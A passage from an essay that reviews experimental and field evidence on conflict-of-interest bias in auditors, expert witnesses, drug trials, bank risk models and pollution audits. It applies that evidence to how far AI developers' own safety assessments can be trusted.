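Auditors are usually paid by the company whose accounts they audit. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments to test whether people can set a partisan role aside when they need to judge impartially.

The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company had bought a loss-making football team and recorded $212 million of goodwill, an intangible asset, although the team would probably never earn anything. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

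Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. When auditors gave their own figures for what the accounts should show, those working for the company again favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some auditors worked out their own figure before they saw the company's, which might have protected them from its influence, but this made no detectable difference.

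Eight percentage points is two extra approvals in every 25 cases, a small effect, but the pressure on the auditors was also very slight. They had no real client, no fee at stake and no need to defend their opinions to anyone. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

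The second experiment tested whether money causes the bias. Moore and colleagues put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company. The buyer and seller stated what they thought it was worth, their agents advised them, and then the buyer and seller negotiated a price. Each agent also privately gave the experimenter a valuation meant to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the average from a panel of accounting and finance professors.

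The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages were too far from the professors' figure to earn the bonus. Lying to the experimenter could only have cost the agents money, so they probably believed what they wrote.

Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 of further business from a satisfied client. Their private valuations did not differ significantly between these pay schemes, but differed greatly according to the agent's role. Even agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, gave private valuations that tended to favour the client's side.

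The experiment was too small, and the sums too trivial, to show that money is harmless. Its 56 agents were spread over two roles and three pay schemes, so each combination had only about nine people, too few to detect a moderate effect. But a role was clearly enough to produce bias without any financial reward. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may even make bias easier to overcome. People who argued one side for pay can tell themselves they did it for the money, whereas people who did it out of loyalty may find it more comfortable to conclude that they were right.

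The agents knew their roles had affected their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. The sellers' agents thought the role had raised their valuation by $0.9 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the professors'. The buyers' agents put the effect at $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million too low. Someone who says "I know I have an interest here, and I've allowed for it" may therefore be sincere and still have allowed for only a small part of it.

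The third experiment used another 112 people, paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents still gave higher valuations than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and how well they knew their clients made no significant difference. The agents could also bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors'. 57% took the bet, but only 25% of the agents' valuations were that close. Agents decided whether to bet about as well as if they had tossed a coin, so a listener could have learned almost nothing about their accuracy from their confidence.

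The agents heard their client's figure before giving their own, so part of the effect may be anchoring on that number. Moore and colleagues found that the client's public valuation did predict the agent's private one, but the agent's role still mattered after they allowed for this. The agents were not professionals, but professional valuators seem to be affected too. In *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues ran two experiments with 331 participants in total and found that a client's interests can sway business valuations.

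### Expert witnesses

Courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous an offender is, and one side usually pays for the answer. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested 108 such experts by deceiving them about who had hired them. The experts had taken free training in two standard scoring tools and agreed to score real case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, which draws on interviews with the researchers, the experts returned three weeks later and met a lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same files, and only four guessed that the case was invented.

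On the Psychopathy Checklist, which runs from 0 to 40, the prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

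The experts' other tool, the Static-99, leaves less to judgement, and their scores on it leaned less toward the side that had hired them. That fits the idea that discretion makes room for bias, although some lean remained. Experts also have to interpret a structured score. Otzipka and Volbert cite work by Chevalier and colleagues in which the way experts reported and interpreted scores on a version of the Static-99 depended on which side usually hired them.

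Most of the experts probably meant to be fair. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that some showed no bias. When the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most at risk of bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts.

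Later experiments have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 people with training in credibility assessment the summary of an abuse case and told them that the defence, the accessory prosecution (lawyers for the alleged victim) or the court had retained them. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation, but those working for the defence gave more weight to facts that undermined the statement than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Having participants compare rival hypotheses in a grid did not significantly reduce this difference. More than half the participants were still students, and their "client" was only a line in an online survey, so the weak result may not apply to experienced witnesses.

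### Company-funded drug trials

The experiments so far used staged assignments and small payments. Drug trials involve real money and, usually, practising doctors. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of company-funded ones would.

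Bias is only one possible reason for the difference. Companies may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, in which case their trials should succeed more often. They may also choose a weak rival drug for comparison or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and either could be deliberate rather than a sincere mistake.

Cochrane also found that conclusions in company-funded papers agreed with the papers' own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other papers. If 90% of other papers drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of company-funded ones would. The figure is rough because only six of the 75 papers bear on this question. This finding is harder to explain by companies choosing good drugs to test, because a drug's merits can't explain a conclusion that its own trial does not support.

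The same gap appears in animal research on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the independent experiments. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded papers favoured the statin in their conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. With so few papers, the difference in conclusions could just about be due to chance. Still, the companies' measurements were, if anything, more cautious, and the lean towards the drug appeared in how they were interpreted.

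The usual quality checks would not have revealed any of this. Cochrane found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Company-funded trials did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment, so a reader who used a standard checklist might have trusted them more. If the same holds for AI developers, good technique in a system card is a stronger reason to believe its measurements than its conclusion.

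### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Professions usually respond to conflicts of interest by telling members to resist and disclose them. To resist a bias, people must correct for it, but they misjudge its size, as the agents' estimates of their own bias showed. Disclosure is more promising because it could restrain the expert and warn the listener. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) note in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that rules on auditor independence rest on the assumption that disclosure reduces bias in professional judgement.

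Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In their experiment, advisers who could examine a jar of coins closely helped people who had seen it only briefly to guess its value. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When this interest was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers discounted the advice by less than they should have. Cain and colleagues think the advisers exaggerated more because they felt it was acceptable once the guessers had been warned, and because they wanted to offset the discount they expected.

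Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden interest says it holds $23, and the listener believes it. When the interest is disclosed, the adviser says $28. The listener, now more suspicious, takes off $3 and guesses $25, which is $5 too high instead of $3.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can lower bias as well as raise it, because it reminds advisers of the norms of their role. Their advice becomes less biased if they think they should put clients first, and more biased if they think they should look after themselves. Other laboratory work has found that disclosure helps when the people receiving the advice can punish bad advisers.

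Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable experiments tend to make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a fair criticism of evidence about motivated reasoning in particular, because a sincere adviser shows none of the signs of a liar. It applies less to Sah's finding about norms, which concerns how the adviser behaves, not whether the listener can detect a lie.

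Disclosure also seems to have little effect on how expert readers judge a paper. When *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly gave some of its peer reviewers the authors' full conflict-of-interest disclosures, those reviewers rated the manuscripts much as the others did. A reader who learns of a conflict still doesn't know how far it affected the conclusion, so may reasonably be unsure how to use the information.

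A general disclosure that AI developers profit from releasing models would add almost nothing, since everyone already knows this. It would be more useful to disclose whether the people who judged a model safe hold shares in the company, or whether management had set the launch date before they reported. These facts would help readers see where to look for bias, but would not remove it.

### How far the evidence goes

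The effects among professionals are modest on average. The auditors who worked for the company still rejected its accounting 71% of the time, and a court can infer only a little about a forensic expert's score from who hired the expert. A conflict of interest alone does not show that a judgement is mistaken.

A modest bias can reverse only close decisions, but those are the ones where outsiders have most reason to want an impartial opinion. Suppose a developer will not release a model whose risk is above 10 on some scale, and its staff underestimate risk by 15%. They would rate a model with a true risk of 20 at 17 and hold it back. They would rate a model with a true risk of 11 at 9.35 and release it, although it is over the limit.

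A more basic objection is that prior beliefs alone may explain what looks like motivated reasoning. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the evidence for motivated reasoning this way. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe how people scrutinise arguments more harshly when those arguments contradict their beliefs, and this can happen whether or not they want to be right.

Such scrutiny can even be rational. If a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, an engineer who was 95% sure that a model was safe should, after an alarm, put the chance of danger at about 30% and still think a false alarm more likely. An outsider who started at 50% should put it at about 89%. They will disagree about whether the test is at fault, and the engineer will look biased to the outsider, though neither has let a wish affect their reasoning.

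Random assignment largely answers this objection for the experiments on auditors, agents and forensic experts. Chance decided who worked for whom, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs on average, and the role must have caused the difference. The objection still applies to experts in real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can show partiality but cannot explain it. A prosecutor, for example, might hire psychologists who already tend to see offenders as dangerous.

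Even the experiments don't prove that people's judgements were biased because they wanted a particular answer. Moore and colleagues suggest that arguments people have prepared in a partisan role come to mind more easily later, which could happen whatever answer they wanted. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding how far to believe a report, because the bias is in the same direction either way. It matters more to someone trying to remove the bias, because if the role alone is enough to produce it, taking away an employee's bonus or shares will not remove it.

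### Safety work at an AI developer

None of the people in these experiments worked for an AI developer, so the results apply to developers' staff only insofar as their situations are similar. They are most similar for adequacy judgements, such as whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is acceptable or whether a simulated network is close enough to a real one. These judgements are at least as open to interpretation as the auditors' five cases, and staff rarely find out whether they were right, so they learn little from experience. The similarity is weaker for measurements, which leave less room for interpretation.

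Employees also have a partisan role, like the participants in the experiments, but they work for the company for years, whereas the forensic experts spent 15 minutes with a lawyer. The experiments don't establish that a longer relationship creates a stronger bias, though that would be natural to expect, since getting to know the client made no significant difference to Moore and colleagues' agents. Public positions may matter too. Those agents advised their clients before giving a private opinion. Similarly, a company that has announced a launch or told legislators that its safeguards work has taken a side before its next assessment begins.

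The pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic closely fits Kunda's idea of a directional goal. He may be right that it led to no unreasonable decisions. But people in these experiments consistently underestimated their own bias, so he would probably have much the same impression even if the pressure had changed some decisions that could reasonably have gone either way.

One of the main differences is that the agents stood to gain a few dollars, while a developer's employees may own shares worth more than their salaries. The finding that pay schemes had no significant effect therefore provides almost no evidence about how a large shareholding affects someone's judgement.

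Many safety researchers also have motives that point the other way. A researcher whose job is to break a model's safeguards earns respect by succeeding, and some took the job because they fear what these systems could do. A catastrophe would also harm them and their families, whereas the auditors who were given a hypothetical case risked nothing by approving the accounts. Within one company, the staff who run the tests may lean towards alarm while the managers who decide on release lean towards reassurance. A published judgement shaped by both groups could lean either way, depending a good deal on who had the final say.

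The experiments mostly tested individuals working alone, but a company reaches its conclusions through several people. Colleagues can catch a flattering assumption if they disagree with it, or add to the bias if they want the same conclusion. If the testers, the analysts and the managers each in turn lower an estimate of risk by 20%, the final figure is about half of what it should be (0.8³ = 0.51).

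Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, unlike real auditors, did not face punishment for fraud. They doubt that the threat of punishment would eliminate the bias, because penalties are distant and uncertain while a client's wishes are immediate, and because people can't correct a bias they don't notice. By the same reasoning, fines for misleading statements about AI risk should deter lies more than sincere optimism.

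Employees and employers also choose each other. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to apply to a company that builds it, and someone who comes to think so may leave. The remaining staff could therefore judge the risk to be lower than outsiders do, even if neither their wishes nor their roles had affected their reasoning. Experiments that assign people to roles at random exclude this selection effect, so they may understate how far a real company's judgement differs from an outsider's. Measuring how biased firms' own figures are when those figures determine what the firms must pay or spend requires records that someone else can check, such as those of banks and polluting plants.

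## What checks of reported figures have found

To measure how far a firm's figures are biased in its favour, researchers need an independent measure of the same thing. They can check a bank's figures against whether borrowers defaulted, and a factory's emissions figures against readings by an engineer the factory does not pay. Loans and emissions suit this kind of check because there are thousands of cases to compare, whereas the disasters that safety judgements concern are rare.

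### German banks' estimates of default

Banks usually prefer to hold less capital against losses than regulators want. Before 2007, a German bank had to hold the same capital against nearly every corporate loan, however safe the borrower. The Basel II rules then let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A formula turns each estimate into a capital requirement, and a lower estimate means a lower requirement.

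Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with what happened to the loans between 2008 and 2012. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample chose the model-based option, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans.

The 45 banks had to switch their loans one portfolio at a time, typically over five years, and the supervisor had to approve the models for each portfolio first. Some approvals came late because the bank had too little data, and others because the supervisor had too many models to examine. In the meantime, each bank reported default probabilities both for loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and for loans whose requirement did not.

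Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks. Bank A has moved its loans to firms of this kind to the new system, while Bank B is waiting for approval. Both must estimate the chance that the toolmaker defaults in the next year. The loan terms may differ, but a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all, so the two estimates should be similar. Only Bank A saves capital by giving a low estimate. Comparing estimates for the same company in the same year removes the effects of the economy and of differences between borrowers. Behn and colleagues also allowed for differences between banks, in case some were more optimistic about all borrowers.

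Banks reported default probabilities that were 22 to 29% lower where those probabilities set their capital requirements than where they did not. The median reported probability was 0.38%. If that was 22 to 29% too low, the correct figure was between 0.49% and 0.54%, and a bank reporting the median should have held about €6 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending instead of €5.19.

Two estimates can differ without showing which is wrong, so Behn and colleagues also looked at actual defaults. Where the estimates set capital requirements, banks predicted on average that 1.8% of loans would default, and 2.6% did. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of the increase came from the loans that banks had rated safest:

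| Reported chance of default within a year | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 on reported figures | Capital per €100 on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The €34.7 billion is a rough estimate of the shortfall, and incentives may not explain all of it. The period included a recession, when even a model built in good faith would tend to predict too few defaults. Grouping loans by the reported figure also exaggerates the gap in the top row, because honest underestimates end up there too. But honest error alone should also put overestimates in the bottom row, and defaults exceeded the reported figures there as well. The comparison of estimates for the same borrower is better evidence of the incentive's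 effect.

### Incentive, discretion and what the banks knew

Banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers. The capital formula is steepest for these borrowers, so lowering their risk estimates by a given amount reduces required capital the most. For the same company in the same year, banks gave lower estimates if they were short of capital or depended more on income from lending. The best-capitalised banks' estimates were, if anything, too high. Larger banks understated risk less than smaller ones, although Behn and colleagues had no firm expectation about size.

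The evidence that discretion made things worse is weaker. Under the simpler version of the model-based option, a bank estimates only the probability of default, while under the advanced version it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. On average, loans under the advanced version had lower capital requirements but higher losses, though the differences tended not to be significant with full statistical controls. In three of the five years, banks understated default probabilities by more under the simpler version.

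The interest rates the banks charged suggest that they knew about the risk. The average rate was 8.8% on loans where the banks' own estimates set capital requirements and 7.9% on other loans, and the difference remained for loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its own low estimates would have had little reason to charge more. The supervisors could not make this comparison because they did not see the interest rates.

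This is good evidence but not proof. Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only about 4% of their observations. Banks may also charge a customer more for reasons other than risk, such as the customer having few other lenders. And the loan officer who sets the price may know things about the borrower that the staff who run the model never learn.

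The extra understatement came from new lending. Banks' estimates understated defaults by more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans outside the model-based system showed no such difference. When an existing borrower moved to the new system, its reported probability of default did not change significantly.

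Behn and colleagues suggest that banks left unfavourable "soft" information, such as a poor impression of a company's managers, out of their models. A bank needed permission to change an approved model but had some choice over its inputs. A sudden cut in the estimates for existing loans would have alerted the supervisor, but a new loan had no earlier estimate to compare with.

Banks' reported figures could also understate risk without any dishonesty. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a borrower's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true chance is 2%. The bank that estimates 1% offers the best terms and wins the business, so only its estimate enters the register. If this happens often, the register will understate risk. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have occurred. But these banks charged more, whereas a bank that wins business through optimism should charge less.

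The researchers conclude that banks "optimized" their capital requirements by using the discretion the rules gave them. They do not allege outright fraud and say they have no evidence that the banks had captured the supervisor. Supervisors had approved every model but examined each one separately, which made a systematic bias hard to see.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler chimney. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so the figures come from an outside firm that depends on the plant for business. They are therefore only indirect evidence about self-assessment.

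The rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, and some auditors probably never took the readings.

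Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
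- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Towards the end, engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. In the clearest case, dust particles, auditors put 73% of these plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed the plant within the limit.

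Emissions vary from day to day, and the engineers usually came a week or two after the auditors, so some readings would have differed even if everyone had been honest. But that variation would make auditors' readings too high about as often as too low, and would not bunch them just under the limit. An auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows he made it up, so this is evidence more of dishonesty than of the sincere bias psychologists have produced in the laboratory.

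Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still put 39% of dust readings in the narrow band below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

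About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the board enforced the rules, as it seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but usually did so, or cut off their power, when they exceeded it tenfold. A few very dirty plants under the old system also enlarge the estimate. It falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

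Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group that got the other changes without it. More inspection alone may achieve little. A companion report, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, gives preliminary results from a separate part of the project that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

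### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis, the agencies rated many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the pool into slices. The slice that takes losses last gets the top rating, AAA, and the issuer generally gains if that slice is larger.

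Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments with different financial incentives at the same rating agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. CDOs given more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. Like the German banks, the agency had a less favourable internal view but used the more favourable one in the rating.

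Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model supported. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest slices, and the CDOs that received the largest adjustments later suffered worse downgrades than the rest. Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as when it omits something important about a deal, but if these adjustments had reflected better information, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

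### Reports that proved reliable or useful

The same German banks produced good estimates when they gained nothing from a low one. For loans still outside the model-based system, they predicted in 2008 that 2.65% would default, and 2.57% did. In each of the next four years their predictions were slightly too high. They made these predictions during the same recession, so they were evidently able to estimate defaults well. They also had a reason to be accurate, because the supervisor used these estimates to decide whether to approve their models.

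Even the understated figures were useful for ranking borrowers by risk. The models that set capital requirements were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. A bank that reports default probabilities of 1% and 3% for two borrowers whose true probabilities are 2% and 6% understates the capital it needs but ranks the borrowers correctly. A supervisor could use that ranking to decide which loans to examine.

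Aviation relies heavily on confidential reports from individuals. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

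A crash in December 1974 had shown the need for such a system. An airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

NASA cautions that the reports cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. A near-miss rate based on them could be badly wrong. But one detailed account of a confusing chart may be enough to get it redrawn, even if nobody knows how many other pilots it confused.

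Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it can similarly avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies that disclosed violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance. The results suggest that regulators were justified in giving these companies less scrutiny.

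In 2004, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico had found, less encouragingly, that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor and concerned reporting more often than emissions. The two findings are compatible. A company that discloses a late form may well be more careful than other companies, but regulators cannot tell from this whether it would disclose a serious leak.

The clearest difference between these cases and the failures is what the person reporting stood to gain. A German bank saved capital by giving a low estimate, whereas a pilot gains nothing by describing a flight as uneventful and gets some protection by admitting a mistake. The German comparison is the best evidence that incentives matter, because the reward for a low figure changed while the banks and borrowers stayed the same. Aviation reporting can't show this by itself, because it differs from bank regulation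 in too many other ways.

How quickly someone can find a mistake also matters. Under Basel rules, banks forecast how much they could lose on their trading in a day, and their capital requirement rises if losses exceed the forecast too often. Each trading day tests the forecast, so a supervisor gets about 250 tests a year. Colliard (2015) points out in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* that models of loan defaults are extremely difficult to test in this way, because they typically look a year ahead and the data are scarce.

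Suppose a bank reports that each of 500 borrowers has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year, when the true chance is 0.5%. If the borrowers default independently, there is a 29% chance that at most one will default that year. One default would not look odd to a supervisor who expected half a default on average, even though the bank had understated the risk fivefold. With a rarer event, such as a catastrophic accident, an understatement of that size could go unnoticed for decades.

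The reliable reports also either estimated a quantity that somebody later observed or described particular events. Doing either is a narrower task than judging whether safety is adequate. A pilot who reports a near miss, for example, does not have to decide whether the airline is safe enough to keep flying.

### Why these cases do not give a base rate

Researchers tend to check figures that people already distrust. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. Griffin and Tang published their work on CDO ratings after many of those ratings had collapsed.

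Checking only suspect reporting systems can make bias look more common than it is. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems are badly biased, and researchers suspect eight of those 10 and four of the 90 sound ones. They will find bias in two-thirds of the 12 they check, although only a tenth of all the systems are biased. Journals that prefer striking results would make the published share higher still. But researchers cannot detect bias where no independent figure exists, so some biased systems may never come under suspicion. Nobody knows how common biased self-reporting is across regulated industries.

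The way researchers choose their cases is less of a problem for comparisons within a study. Whatever their reasons for choosing German banks, Behn and colleagues found that the banks gave lower estimates for the same borrowers when low estimates saved them capital. They also cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings. In Gujarat, plants were assigned to the new arrangements at random. These results are strong evidence that incentives can change reported figures substantially.

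These findings do not provide a correction that can be applied elsewhere. In the German study, the understatement ranged from about ninefold for the safest loans to about 20% for the riskiest, and it disappeared at the banks with the most capital. Someone who adjusted another firm's risk estimate by that study's average would have no reason to think the adjustment was the right size.

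## Telling honest error from motivated bias and deceit

A firm can understate a risk for four reasons: an unlucky test result, a poor method used in good faith, judgement biased by its wishes, or a lie. Only the last two have anything to do with its interests. Someone who learns only that the firm's estimate was too low can't tell which reason applies.

### Four kinds of error

A reported figure is the sum of three parts:

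report = true value + lean + noise

The lean is bias in the statistical sense, the part that averaging doesn't remove. To classify an error, an outsider needs to know whether the lean depends on what the firm stands to gain, and whether the firm privately believes its own report. Suppose a system has a true risk of 10 on some scale and the firm reports 7:

| Kind of error | Does the lean depend on the firm's stake? | Does the firm believe its report? | How 10 became 7 |
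|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | There is no lean | Yes | The test happened to give a low reading, and the next might be 13 |
| Honest systematic error | No | Yes | The tests miss a class of attack, and would miss it whatever the firm stood to gain |
| Motivated bias | Yes | Yes | Staff settled doubtful points in the firm's favour, and would have reported 10 if it had nothing to gain |
| Strategic misreporting | Yes | No | Staff concluded that the risk was 10, and the firm published 7 |

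A firm's stake has biased its report if the same people, with the same evidence, would have reported a different figure had the firm gained from a high one. Outsiders can't observe this for a single report, so they have to look for close comparisons, such as the one between German banks lending to the same borrower.

Most real errors probably combine honest mistakes, motivated bias and deceit. If a firm reports a risk of 5 when the true figure is 10, a poor test might account for two points of the gap, wishful thinking for one, and someone lowering the figure before publication for the other two.

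*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) divides forecasting errors differently, into delusions (or honest mistakes), deception, and bad luck. The first group includes both an engineer who uses an outdated method and one who has persuaded herself that a low figure is right, although removing the firm's stake would change only the second engineer's figure.

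### Why direction alone proves little

People often treat a run of errors in a firm's favour as proof of bad faith. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, made this argument about 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects worth $90 billion. In 86% of the projects, the final cost was higher than the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Across all the projects, it was 28% higher on average. They reasoned that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they did not claim final proof.

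But honest errors can also run mostly in one direction. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks have overrun, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe, psychology students, who had little to gain by fooling anyone, took 55 days on average to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had predicted.

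Errors can also lean in one direction when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a developer builds many systems, each with a true risk of 10. Its test readings average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and it releases a system whenever the reading is under 10. If the readings follow a bell curve, those under 10 average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, which is 10 − (0.8 × 2), or about 8.4. The readings for the systems held back average about 11.6, but the public never sees them. Every released system is therefore riskier than its published figure, even though nobody has distorted a result.

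A stricter limit widens the gap. If the developer releases only systems with readings under 8, their average reading is about 7, and the published figures are three points too low instead of 1.6. Someone who took the gap as a measure of dishonesty would think the more cautious developer was less honest.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this happens whenever noisy forecasts influence which projects go ahead. They also simulated it with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. Plausible errors were enough to produce large cost overruns and benefit shortfalls among the chosen projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception in transport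 planning, but argue that a record of errors in one direction can't establish it.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, reproduced in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. A safety team that tries three safeguards and keeps the one with the best test result will overrate it in the same way.

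The standard correction is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its group because an extreme reading is probably extreme partly by luck. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did the blogger, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Suppose the systems' true risks also vary around 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Luck and real differences then contribute equally to the variation in readings, so the best estimate for a system with a reading of 8 is 9. A developer that publishes 8 because it doesn't know about the correction is making an honest systematic error. If it keeps publishing 8 after someone has explained the correction, honest error becomes a less likely explanation.

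### What would separate selection from motivated bias

Suppose a second developer has the same tests and the same release rule, but its staff sincerely lean one point towards low readings. Its readings average 9 over all systems, and it releases 69% of them instead of half. The released systems have an average reading of 8.0, compared with 8.4 at the unbiased developer. An outsider who sees only the published figures would have great difficulty telling the two developers apart, but three checks would separate them:

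- The full record, including systems held back, averages 10 at the unbiased developer and 9 at the biased one.
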